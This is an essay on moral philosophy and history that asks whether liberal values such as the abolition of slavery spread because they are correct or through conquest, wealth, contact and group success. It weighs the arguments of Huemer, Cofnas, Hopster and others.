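# Do values spread because they are correct or because they make groups succeed?

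## The question and the ways a value can spread

Some values spread across most of the world, while others stay with the people who first held them. Philosophers, historians, economists and psychologists disagree about why. Some think people accepted certain values because those values are correct. Others explain the spread by how the values affected the groups that held them, the conditions in which people lived, or who had children. Most of the debate is about the spread, over recent centuries, of the belief that people are moral equals whom nobody may coerce or injure without good reason.

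Many societies once accepted slavery, and Aristotle classed the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. Today no state recognises one person's legal ownership of another. In *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, Schwarz and Allain (2021) searched the constitutions, criminal codes and labour laws of all 193 members of the United Nations. They distinguish abolishing slavery, which means removing the laws that allow ownership, from prohibiting it, which means punishing anyone who enslaves another person in fact. Although every state had abolished slavery, 94 of them, or 49%, appeared to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade. States that had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely to have passed such laws. The count is provisional because it relied on published and sometimes machine-translated statutes, but a few missed laws would not close the gap.

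The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that states abolished slavery because it was unjust. The historian Eric Williams had proposed in 1944 that the slave economy of the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Williams's thesis discredited, and their figures for Britain count against it. British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805, two years before Parliament completed its ban on the slave trade, and 15% by 1850. Kaufmann and Pape put the cost of Britain's campaign against the trade at about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and some 5,000 Britons died in it. Ships, courts and diplomacy made up only 0.05 percentage points of that cost. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, beginning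 with the slave trade itself, so the total depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept.

If Britain was losing money by suppressing the slave trade, it had some other reason to continue. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on whether to end the Royal Navy's patrols against slave ships. They found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than any other factor, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Kaufmann and Pape also find a moral motive, though a more parochial one. Protestant Dissenters wanted to root out corruption in English society, and they saw the slave trade as one example of it. The historian Robin Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that after the loss of the American colonies, part of the British ruling class came to see abolition as a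 fitting aim of imperial policy. He adds that in 1807 Westminster did not want to leave the moral credit to the United States Congress, which was about to end slave imports. He also points to the revolt of enslaved people in Saint-Domingue and the creation of Haiti, whose founders had defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery.

So a British voter, a minister in London and a Haitian soldier could each have helped end slavery for a different reason. Huemer thinks such local stories leave out the main fact, that so many countries moved the same way on so many issues (the next section covers his evidence).

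### Liberal values, group success and "correct"

Huemer defines liberal values broadly, as the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. By that standard nearly every ethicist today is a liberal, and the word is not tied to any political party. Huemer insists that the three parts belong together. He contrasts them with an invented view, "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible. Nobody would expect those three beliefs to spread or decline together. If liberal values form one outlook, their joint rise needs a joint explanation. If they are more like schliberalism, separate causes would be enough to explain the end of slavery, the decline of torture and votes for women.

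Group success means a group's gain in wealth, cohesion, numbers, territory or military strength relative to other groups. A country whose sugar output holds steady while its rivals' output triples has therefore fallen behind. The term does not imply approval, since a group can succeed in this sense by robbing its neighbours.

"Correct" is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about whether there is anything for a moral belief to be correct about. Moral realists agree that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of these claims are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, and "realism" here means this stronger view. On this view, "slavery is wrong" was as true in Aristotle's Athens as it is now, and Aristotle failed to see it.

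Antirealists deny that there are such facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts them into three camps. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, saying "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist thinks of claims about what God wants. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that they depend on us. A diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone believes, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that, and non-objectivists think wrongness is more like the price.

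Noncognitivists and error theorists have no use for the claim that a value spread because it was correct. Non-objectivists can make some sense of it, since a person can know that slavery is wrong in the same way they can know a diamond's price, even though both depend on people's attitudes. On the simplest version of this view, slavery is wrong only because people disapprove of it, so its wrongness cannot explain why they began to disapprove. A version that ties wrongness to what people would think if they were better informed avoids this circularity, because people do sometimes become better informed.

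The philosophers Sterelny and Fraser treat moral facts as facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it, and they call true moral beliefs a "fuel for success". If they are right, a value could make a group prosper and be correct for the same reason. They claim that this only partly vindicates morality, since things other than truth also shaped moral thinking.

Moral realism alone does not explain why any value spread. A realist can consistently think that moral facts exist and that nobody has good grounds for beliefs about them. Huemer, who is a realist, allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may count as knowledge.

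### Seven channels

A value's share is the fraction of people who hold it. To see how a share can rise, imagine two towns, Easton and Weston, with 1,000 adults each. Everyone in Easton thinks people should be free to worship as they like, and nobody in Weston does, so the share of toleration across the two towns is 50%.

Persuasion is the most familiar way for a value to spread. A Weston preacher reads an Easton pamphlet, cannot answer it, changes her mind, and persuades 199 neighbours to do the same. The share rises to 60% because people changed their minds after hearing reasons, or at least something that worked on them like reasons.

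Conquest can spread a value without first changing anyone's mind. Easton's militia takes Weston and makes toleration the law there, and the beliefs follow later if children grow up taking the law for granted. The standard real example is the American Civil War, where the Emancipation Proclamation became enforceable in the Confederate states as Union armies defeated them. Strong states can also force a norm on others without annexing them, as Britain did in 1850 when, after a short war, it pressed Brazil into enforcing its ban on slave imports.

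Third, a value can spread because the group that holds it grows faster. Suppose that Easton's merchants of different faiths trust each other, food gets cheaper, fewer people die young, and the town grows to 3,000 while Weston stays at 1,000. Now 75% of the two towns' people favor toleration, though nobody in Weston has changed their views.

Migration can produce the same figure. Suppose 500 people leave Weston for jobs in Easton and take up its habits of worship, so that 1,500 of the 2,000 now hold the value. If the newcomers keep Weston's views instead, the share doesn't change and Easton becomes a divided town.

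Copying happens when Weston's council notices that Easton is richer and adopts Easton's rules on religion. The councillors don't need an opinion on whether persecution is wrong. They may also copy the wrong thing, because Easton's wealth may come from its harbour.

Differences in family size can change how common a value is within a single town. Suppose a town has 500 tolerant couples who each raise three surviving children and 500 intolerant couples who each raise two. If every child keeps the parents' view, the next generation has 1,500 tolerant members and 1,000 intolerant ones, so the tolerant share rises from 50% to 60%. If a third of the tolerant couples' children become intolerant, the share falls to 40% despite the larger families.

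Finally, people's values may change in direct response to their conditions. If harvests stop failing in both towns, people may worry less about surviving the winter and, one by one, become more tolerant of how their neighbours pray, even though no one has argued with them or ruled them and they have copied no one.

Conquest, faster growth, migration and copying all depend on differences between groups. Together they are usually called cultural group selection, in which a norm spreads because groups that hold it grow, conquer, attract members or are imitated more than groups that do not. The groups must compete, but only in the sense that they have different norms and fare differently. They need not fight or even know that they are competing. If Weston became just like Easton, none of these four processes could operate. Persuasion, births and direct response would continue as before, since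 each can work within one group.

The abolition of slavery shows two ways in which this scheme is too simple. First, a group's success can spread a value that did nothing to produce that success. Abolition cost Britain money and trade, on Kaufmann and Pape's figures, yet Britain could force it on Brazil and Cuba because it had the strongest navy. To show that a value spread because it made its holders strong, one therefore has to show that the strength came from the value, not just that strong groups held it.

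The second is that a value can become law without gaining many new believers. Kaufmann and Pape trace several of the decisive votes in Britain to the balance of power in domestic politics, which at times forced one of the mainstream factions to bargain with the abolitionists, an arrangement they call a "saintly logroll". Because laws reflect who had the votes, a map of abolition dates is an imperfect guide to what people in those countries believed.

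### What made a value spread, and whether it is justified

What caused a value to spread is a separate question from whether there is good reason to hold it. Lincoln fought the Civil War to preserve the Union, and he issued the Emancipation Proclamation as a war measure. It raised the morale of Union troops and weakened the South by drawing slaves away from their masters. That is a fair account of how most American slaves became free, and the injustice of slavery plays almost no part in it. It does not follow that emancipation was unjustified.

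People often confuse whether a value is correct with why it spread. Someone who admires a value may assume that it spread on its merits, and someone who learns that it spread by force may assume that it has no merit. The philosopher Michael T. Dale separates the two questions in his version of a well-known argument against moral realism. Its causal premise is that natural selection explains our moral beliefs, and its epistemic premise is that natural selection does not track moral truth. The argument needs both, because the causal premise alone gives no reason to doubt our moral beliefs. Natural selection also explains our eyesight, and we trust that.

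Tracking truth is easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes David Armstrong's 1973 comparison between a belief that reliably indicates the truth and a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and has two thermometers, one that works and one that has been stuck at 20 for years. Both readings are correct. If the room cools to 12, the working thermometer falls to 12 and the stuck one still reads 20, because only the working one had been reading 20 as a result of the room's temperature.

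A truth-tracking process tends to produce a belief because the belief is true, much as a working thermometer shows a temperature because the room is at that temperature. Other processes can still produce true beliefs by luck, just as a jammed thermometer can happen to show the right temperature. Finding the jam removes the reason to trust the reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is wrong. How much an unflattering origin should count against a value in particular has long been disputed, and this report covers the arguments later.

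The test is hard to apply to morals. We can check a thermometer by comparing it with another one, or by opening the window to see whether the reading changes. If there are moral facts, most realists think the basic ones could not have been otherwise, so we cannot change them and see whether our beliefs follow. We can only compare one person's moral judgment with another's, which was formed in much the same way. The sceptics Huemer answers make this point about cultures, arguing that people cannot show that their culture's values are correct by appealing to those same values.

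How a value spread is some evidence of whether it spread because it was correct, though weaker evidence than it looks. An army can win for a good cause or a bad one, so conquest seems to spread values whether or not they are correct. Sterelny and Fraser's view would allow an exception if good norms help to make armies strong. Persuasion seems more likely to favor correct values, but only where sound arguments persuade better than bad ones.

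Four explanations of the liberal trend each emphasize a different way that values spread. The first is that liberal values spread because they are correct, mainly through people who noticed a moral error and persuaded others. The second is that they spread mainly from group to group, because they made the groups that held them rich, cohesive or strong. The third is that security and wealth change what people want, whichever group they belong to. The fourth is based on how many children people have and whether those children keep their parents' values. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same society, and their effects could oppose each other. For example, the holders of a value can win every argument and still have too few children to maintain their share of the population.

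## The case that liberal values spread because they are correct

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer uses history as evidence for moral realism. He asks why people in nearly every country have given up moral beliefs their ancestors thought obvious, and why so many have changed in the same direction. He concludes that the old beliefs were false and the new ones are closer to the truth.

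### The trend

Huemer puts the European murder rate at about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and about 3 when he was writing, using United Nations data that end in 2011. In a town of 10,000 people, that is a drop from three or four murders a year to one every three years. For killing in general, he goes back further, using estimates from seven small-scale societies that anthropologists studied and sixteen prehistoric sites. These suggest that between 10% and 30% of people in such societies were killed by other people. The range is rough because these 23 cases are used to represent most of human existence, and they come only from places where skeletons survived or anthropologists visited.

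Falling death rates are also weak evidence of a change in values, because better policing can lower the murder rate without changing anyone's opinions. Huemer grants that many things may have reduced violence. His better evidence is about what people admired or tolerated. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting vice president of the United States, killed the former Treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks. The historian Henry Adams wrote in 1891 that war could "purify as well as debase". Medieval law made gossip, stealing cabbages and talking back to one's parents capital offences.

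Laws moved in the same direction. Over four hundred years, the governments of Europe and most of the world abolished torture. Women began to win the vote in many countries around 1920, and the United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s. By modern standards there were no genuine democracies in 1800. By 2010 about half of all countries were democracies, which Huemer defines as scoring 6 or more on the Polity index, a rating of governments from −10 to 10. Democracy spread to as many new countries in about the last twenty years of that period as in the previous two hundred. Huemer wrote that it "appears poised to take over the globe", but it has not done so in the sixteen years since his data end.

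Huemer also counts the end of empires as evidence. He thinks the British had the power to keep their empire but gave it up because they "had a conscience", whereas Genghis Khan would have executed someone like Gandhi. This is his most doubtful example, because Britain came out of the Second World War deep in debt and Huemer does not try to separate the role of conscience from the cost of keeping the empire.

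### What a rival explanation has to do

Many philosophers who doubt realism offer debunking explanations, which account for a moral belief without assuming it is true. Some rely on evolution. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who thought so left more surviving offspring.

Huemer argues that the debunker's argument fails whether or not liberal values also help people leave descendants. If they always helped, they should have appeared long ago, since humans lived for some two hundred thousand years before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution can explain why people used to approve of conquest but not why they stopped. Huemer welcomes that result, because it casts doubt on illiberal beliefs but not on liberal ones.

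The remaining possibility is that liberal values began to help only recently, as societies changed. Huemer objects that genes cannot change that fast. Open racism was respectable in America until the 1960s, and no gene for racism disappeared from the population in that decade. He also sees no reason to think that racists began having fewer children than other people, or that supporters of democracy had more children than supporters of dictatorship.

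The trilemma rules out little beyond explanations that rely on genetic change. (A later section covers Huemer's separate objection to the idea that the same genes produce liberal beliefs once people feel secure.) When people copy a rich neighbour or obey a conqueror, a norm can spread within a generation without any genetic change. Huemer therefore needs another argument against cultural explanations, and most of his case rests on it.

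He agrees that people today learn from their culture that slavery is wrong, but he asks why the culture changed. Even if industry made slavery unprofitable, that would not explain why women won the vote, governments gave up torture and war lost its glory over the same few centuries. If each change had its own local cause, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook.

A simplified calculation, which is not Huemer's, illustrates the argument. He lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonization. If opinion on each issue was equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction, independently of the others, the chance that all nine moved in the liberal direction is one in 2⁹, or one in 512. But if a single cause, such as growing wealth, pushed opinion in the liberal direction on all nine,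 their agreement would not be a coincidence. So the coincidence argument counts against many separate local causes, but not against one cause with wide effects.

### How a moral truth could change a society

Huemer models his explanation on the history of science. In one ancient Egyptian account the Earth was the offspring of Sky and Moisture, and medieval doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids. Nobody takes these old disagreements as proof that there is no fact about how the Earth formed, and astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree about it. If there are moral facts and people have even a poor way of finding them, Huemer would expect early societies to disagree about morals and later ones to converge, which he thinks has happened. He also expects moral thinking to grow more subtle and technical, and notes that recent moral philosophy is more intricate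 than Plato's. This is poor support for his explanation, because astrology also grew more intricate without being true.

He proposes a gradual mechanism. He assumes that people can know some moral truths by thought alone, as they can in mathematics. Emotion, upbringing and self-interest distort this ability, though less in some people than in others. The less biased people notice errors in the customs around them, but usually only errors they can see without departing far from those customs. Locke defended religious toleration in 1689 but refused it to atheists in the same work, because he thought their oaths were worthless. Once people had accepted toleration for all believers, extending it to atheists was a much smaller step.

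Huemer thinks that reformers like Locke tend to win. People who see through a common error are likely to reason better than those who defend it. They are also more likely to be authors, professors or political leaders, so more people listen to them.

This account also lets Huemer answer a sceptic who says that we condemn slavery only because our society taught us to, and that we would have accepted it in the American South two centuries ago. He replies that most of us also believe the Earth is 4.5 billion years old only because our society taught us to, and that in most other centuries we would have learned something false. We still know the Earth's age, because scientists worked it out by a reliable method before the rest of us learned it. Our belief that slavery is wrong can be knowledge in the same way if a reliable process of reform produced it.

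Huemer holds that moral facts cause nothing, so it is hard to see how the injustice of slavery could explain a law against it. His answer is that some explanations work by showing that an outcome was likely. He argues that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people were likely to come to see it as unjust. Because people tend to abolish what they see as seriously unjust, they were likely to abolish slavery. Similarly, if twenty clerks add up the same column of figures and most of them get 612, the best explanation mentions that the total is 612, even though the total doesn't cause their answers.

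Other realists think that moral facts do have effects. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, describes the Cornell realists, such as Richard Boyd and David Brink, who think the badness of slavery could itself have helped cause abolition. On this naturalist view, the injustice of slavery consists in ordinary facts such as suffering and domination. Those facts had many effects, including the revolt in Saint-Domingue, so injustice could have helped end slavery even if no reformer had any special insight.

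One objection to the naturalist version is that a historian could describe the whippings and the revolt without using the word "unjust", so the moral fact seems to be only a label. A naturalist can reply that a physicist could describe the motion of water molecules without using the word "hot", yet heat still boils water. Huemer finds it improbable that we learn moral facts by observation, and he sets that kind of realism aside.

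Peter Singer and Derek Parfit give reason a similar role. Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* that reasoning tends to extend moral concern to more people. Someone who justifies his conduct to his neighbours on impartial grounds has trouble explaining why those grounds don't also apply to people outside the village. In *On What Matters*, Parfit claims that people would largely agree about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Nobody has ever met those conditions, so history cannot confirm his claim directly. His claim also does not depend on the liberal trend, as Huemer's does.

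### Would any history have looked like progress?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the treatment of women have improved, but deny that this gives much reason to expect people to converge on the moral truth. They first argue that we would think well of modern Western values whether or not they were correct, because the processes that produced those values also produced us. They also consider it trivial that past values moved toward the present ones.

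The effect appears even when values change at random. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right each generation, depending on a coin toss, and the people alive at the end judge their ancestors by their own values. Their values are typically 2 steps from those of four generations earlier and about 3.2 steps from those of ten generations earlier, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of tosses. So more recent ancestors seem more sensible.

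The coin does not explain all of Huemer's evidence, however. A society that followed a coin would turn back as often as it went on, whereas Huemer describes movement in one direction for centuries. Historians can test this, without deciding which direction is better, by checking whether countries that extended rights in one half-century tended to do so again in the next. Some places have turned back. Southern US states passed segregation laws after emancipation, and France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802 after abolishing it in 1794. But if such reversals are rare and the trend is nearly as steady as Huemer thinks, something was driving it, though not necessarily the correctness of liberal values.

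Huemer gives a reason for trusting liberal values that does not depend on already holding them. He argues that they run against the biases we would expect people to have. Groups that taught loyalty to insiders tended to survive and expand at the expense of others, so we would expect people to think their own group matters more. If natural selection favoured men who guarded their paternity, we would also expect people to hate adultery, especially by wives. Neither bias explains the belief that all persons are moral equals. This is a good defence against these two kinds of bias, but other biases may favour liberal values. Merchants who trade with strangers, for example, gain from a norm that strangers deserve fair treatment.

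Forethought's essay also suggests that the liberal trend may be a single historical development that could have gone differently. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Neither claim can be tested. A realist could reply that a German victory would only have delayed the trend. That reply assumes that moral beliefs converge on the truth as beliefs about chemistry do, which is the point in dispute.

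The spread of liberal values across so many countries would be stronger evidence that they are correct if the countries had adopted them independently, but many did not. Britain pressed other states to abolish slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from within one country, where the president of the Mormon Church, under intense federal pressure, announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If a hundred countries followed one powerful example, their agreement is closer to one observation than to a hundred. Huemer's comparison with science depends on cases in which people reached liberal conclusions on their own, and a list of abolition dates doesn't show which cases those are.

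Some changes also look like moral regress, and people may overlook them because it is often taboo to say that the past did something better. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the view of a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible summed over everyone who lives. On that view the shift to small families has been a great loss, since the United States would have more than a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. They also mention the huge rise in imprisonment and, at greater length, factory farming. They admit that a utilitarian could dispute every case. Small families do not count against a liberal trend as Huemer defines it, though they may count against his claim that there has been moral progress. The rise in imprisonment is a bigger problem for him, because his definition includes opposition to needless coercion.

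MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that people who faced discrimination or subjugation won much of the progress themselves, by persuading, protesting and striking. If so, reform may have depended less on who noticed a wrong than on whether its victims could campaign against it. The general tendency toward moral accuracy that Huemer proposes would then fail where the victims cannot campaign.

### Whether reasoning did the work

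Huemer's mechanism also depends on reformers persuading people with good reasons. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the evidence that moral reasoning causes moral progress and concluded that nobody knows whether it does. They focused on Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people improve their moral beliefs by noticing that they treat like cases differently.

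In one of the trolley experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite, volunteers judged whether it was right to push a man to his death to save five people, and whether it was right to divert a trolley so that one person died instead of five. Those who read about the push first rated the diversion about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. That is a small shift for a theory that has to explain how people came to think slavery unjust. The result has other possible explanations, and the experiment did not concern equality. Rehren and Blunden also cite a review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection, most of which found no significant effect on moral judgments.

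The historical evidence is also weak. To show that reasoning changed people's minds about slavery, a historian would need to know what the same individuals believed at different times and what they were thinking about in between. Nobody collected such data in 1780, and Rehren and Blunden know of no historical case with such records.

They limit their criticism to theories on which large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. Huemer needs only a few people to see an error by reasoning, because their conclusion could then spread through their prestige or through pressure to conform. But prestige spreads an eminent person's mistakes as readily as their insights, so Huemer's account depends on eminent people usually being right about morals. That is hard to believe given his own quotations, in which Aristotle defends wars to capture slaves and Nietzsche writes that a good war hallows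 every cause. Huemer can say that reformers only need to be slightly more reliable than their opponents over the long run, but he does not test whether they were.

Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), goes further and denies that there was any convergence for moral realism to explain. He thinks there is strong evidence of moral agreement across cultures and throughout history, and that societies therefore never started from the disagreement Huemer describes. Sauer does believe in moral progress, and even thinks social change is biased toward it, but he attributes this to cultural evolution and to institutions that store what people have learned. Even if people have always agreed on basic values, Huemer's evidence remains. People may always have valued fairness but disagreed about whether slaves were owed it, and this kind of disagreement has narrowed.

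### The objection to non-naturalist realism

Leffler accepts more of Huemer's account than most critics do. He agrees that there has been moral progress, that much of it consisted of convergence on liberal values, and that genetic evolution cannot explain the details. He objects to Huemer's non-naturalism, the view that moral facts cause nothing and that we know them by rational intuition.

Leffler's argument starts from the claim that social and psychological influences such as prejudice, fashion and group loyalty shape our moral beliefs to a large extent. If these influences are not connected with the non-natural moral facts, our beliefs are very unlikely to match those facts. If they are connected, the connection needs an explanation, and Leffler thinks that any explanation relying on inert facts and rational intuition will be worse than an ordinary one from social science.

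For comparison, he uses the hypothesis that trade between countries makes war less likely by improving people's opinions of one another. Researchers could test this by checking whether peace follows trade. Huemer's account is harder to test because it does not predict when or where anyone will grasp a moral truth, and grasping a truth may feel exactly like grasping a falsehood. It also requires inert moral facts and a special way of knowing them, neither of which appears in other explanations of social change.

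Leffler's dilemma is less decisive than his comparison of explanations. He calls an influence "contingent" if it does not reliably connect our beliefs with the non-natural facts, and he counts social learning as contingent because people pass on falsehoods as well as truths. But textbooks also contain falsehoods, and we still learn science from them. The comparison does not entirely favor Leffler either. Trade might explain peace without explaining votes for women, and he does not defend any single rival explanation that covers the whole trend. He grants that Huemer's theory gives a unified account of scientific and moral progress. The theory explains more than the trade hypothesis, but it is much harder to test.

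Even if Leffler is right, many views on which there are moral truths could still be true. The argument doesn't rule out the naturalist version, because its moral facts can have effects, or the Kantian view that moral truths come from what rational agents must accept. It also doesn't affect quasi-realists, who take moral judgments to express attitudes but still want to speak of moral truth. Nor does it support people who think there are no moral truths, since it assumes that progress has happened.

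### What survives of Huemer's case

Huemer wanted to show that debunking explanations fail and that history gives positive evidence for realism. The second claim is weaker, because the trend toward liberal values supports realism only if it would have been less likely without moral truth. Suppose someone starts with even odds on liberal realism and thinks the trend was 80% likely if realism is true and 20% likely if it is false. They should end up 80% confident in realism. If they then learn that wealth or trade would probably have produced the same trend, and raise the 20% to 70%, their confidence should fall to about 53%, because the trend is now only weak evidence for realism, even though it is as large and steady as before.

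Huemer has a better defence against debunkers. His trilemma rules out recent genetic change as the explanation, and his coincidence argument means that any rival explanation must account for changing attitudes to slavery, torture and suffrage together. Someone who already has good reasons to think slavery unjust can consistently say that its injustice helps explain why it ended. Naturalists can say this most easily, because on their view injustice has effects. Huemer claims only that his explanation is the best "until a better explanation appears", and the philosophers Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster have since proposed rivals that don't rely on moral insight.

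## The case that self-interest, empathy and contact produced the same trend

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) proposes a single cause for the trend that Huemer's coincidence argument does not rule out. Most people in any society dislike it when the strong bully, rob or threaten them. Cofnas argues that this dislike would push societies toward liberal values whether or not those values are correct, and that safer lives then make people more sensitive to the suffering of others. Hopster gives a larger role to contact between societies. Both philosophers reject an assumption shared by Huemer and many of his opponents, that we should expect the values of different cultures to drift apart if there are no moral facts.

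### Majorities that push back

An alpha male rules a chimpanzee group because he, perhaps with an ally, can beat any other individual. Cofnas thinks early humans lived in much the same way. He argues that a couple of hundred thousand years ago, subordinate men banded together to stop anyone from dominating them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Cofnas's main evidence is that every nomadic foraging society on record forbids one man to give another direct orders and requires hunters to share the meat of large animals. This equality did not extend beyond the group, and neighbouring peoples were often at war.

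Farming brought hierarchy back. Settlements grew too large for people to keep an eye on one another, and militarised farming societies displaced the foragers around them. Their subjects still resented abuse, but a king with an army was harder to resist than the one strong man a forager had faced, so progress was slow. When majorities did gain political power, they tended to use it to win better treatment for themselves. On this view, the liberal trend is partly a return to something old. The economist Robin Hanson similarly suggests in *Testing Moral Progress* that people in industrial societies are going back to forager values as they grow richer.

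Self-interest explains why people demand rights for themselves, but not why they grant rights to others. Cofnas therefore distinguishes several forms of liberalism. Narrow within-society liberalism covers only the people who hold political power, such as men or a dominant ethnic group. Broad within-society liberalism covers everyone in the society, and between-society liberalism covers outsiders. The American revolutionaries fought for the narrow kind, demanding equality with the British while keeping their slaves.

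Narrow liberalism tends to broaden partly because other groups copy the demand for rights. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state constitution, which said all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman, and died in the Terror. Cofnas asks why, if the men who won these revolutions had seen a moral truth, they failed to see that it also covered women and slaves. He thinks they were pursuing their own interests, and that the people who copied them probably were too. But he also says Freeman presumably won because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement, and many abolitionists had nothing to gain from her freedom.

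Cofnas uses empathy to explain people like them. People tend to feel for those they live among, unless fear or hatred prevents it. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved Africans, and abolitionists handed out drawings of the conditions on slave ships. Sympathy may also help norms last. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that medieval rules of etiquette were much more likely to survive to the present if they forbade something disgusting. If the same is true of other upsetting acts, rules against harming people should also be more likely to last.

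Cofnas also thinks that better policing and greater wealth reduce violence, and that people who rarely see violence react to it more strongly. Europeans once watched executioners burn criminals alive. Later they watched hangings, then moved the hangings indoors, and many countries eventually abolished the death penalty.

This step is the weakest in Cofnas's argument, and he admits it is difficult to test directly. Elsewhere he points out that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although nobody thinks Americans became more opposed to murder. If peace makes people more sensitive to violence, their opposition should have grown. He could reply that the effect takes generations. He also cites a comparison of skeletons in which 2.7% of Inca, Aztec and Maya remains showed signs of violent trauma, against 13.4% of hunter-gatherer remains. Those states kept better order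 than foragers did but were not liberal, so peace alone is not enough to make a society liberal.

### Why concern stops at the border

Cofnas thinks modern societies have converged on fairly strong liberalism toward all their own members but only moderate liberalism toward everyone else. No mainstream politician proposes to share a country's resources with the world according to need. When Cofnas wrote, the United States spent less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and Sweden, famous for its welfare state, gave only a slightly larger share. In a 2017 survey, 57% of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, while 6% thought it spent too little.

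Wars between states may have become rarer for reasons that have little to do with respect for foreigners. Two groups that both want peace may still fight because neither trusts the other to keep a truce, so each is tempted to strike first. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his group was tired of killing but that the others were treacherous. A central authority that punishes attackers removes this fear, and Cofnas thinks that trade, the United Nations and above all nuclear weapons have done something similar for states. People could then give up martial values because they no longer needed them.

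The pattern fits Cofnas's explanation well. Foreigners cannot vote or strike in the country whose budget is at stake, and most of its citizens never meet them. If people were coming to see that all persons are moral equals, it would be odd for them to apply that insight less to foreigners. Huemer can answer that bias toward one's own group is the hardest to overcome, so he would also expect reform to reach foreigners last. That is consistent with his theory, but Cofnas's explanation predicts the pattern more directly.

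### Contact, shared experience and useful norms

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, disputes the coincidence argument by arguing that the changes were not independent. Campaigners against slavery were often fighting racism too, decolonization spread democracy, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. The earlier figure of one in 512 assumed that all nine of Huemer's issues moved independently. If slavery, segregation, colonization, democracy and women's suffrage moved together, and torture moved with execution, only four independent movements remain, counting war and murder separately. By this rough calculation, which is not Hopster's, the chance that all four went in the liberal direction is one in 16.

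Countries also influenced one another, and not only by force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 came out of bargaining at the United Nations, so the many countries that endorsed it did not arrive at the idea of human dignity independently. Because people tend to conform to those around them, Hopster thinks it would have been surprising if centuries of globalization had not produced a roughly shared outlook.

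Mutual influence explains why countries moved together, but not why they moved in a liberal direction, as Hopster acknowledges. He attributes the direction partly to shared experience. Europe's memory of Nazi rule strengthened the liberal wave after 1945, as did the later collapse of the Soviet Union. He also thinks that moral norms usually solve practical problems, and that societies with similar problems tend to find similar solutions. Industrial economies brought people of different ethnicities into lasting contact and let employers replace slave labour with wage labour.

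Hopster's best case is slavery. People disputed its morality long before the abolitionists gained ground, which counts against the view that slavery ended because people recognised its injustice. He draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once the market economy offered a workable alternative to forced labour. This is compatible with Britain having lost money by abolition, since a country with a workable alternative can give up forced labour while it is still profitable.

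The appeal to historical lessons is less convincing. People draw different lessons from the same war, and many Germans concluded from the First World War that they should fight again and win. People who took the Nazi period as a warning against racism must already have cared about its victims. Hopster also counts it as a strength that antirealists can explain moral regress as easily as progress, but an explanation that fits either direction gets little support from the fact that history went one way.

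### Animals, who cannot press their interests

Concern for animals is hard to explain by self-interest, because animals cannot protest, vote or rebel. Cofnas grants that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animal welfare, and concludes that pressure from the victims is not always necessary for such a change. He does not say in detail what else could cause it, but greater sensitivity to violence is the obvious candidate. Someone who can no longer bear to watch a hanging may also be unable to bear a dogfight. If so, people should care most about suffering they can see, in animals that resemble us or live with us, which would fit the fact that many people love their dogs but buy meat from factory farms.

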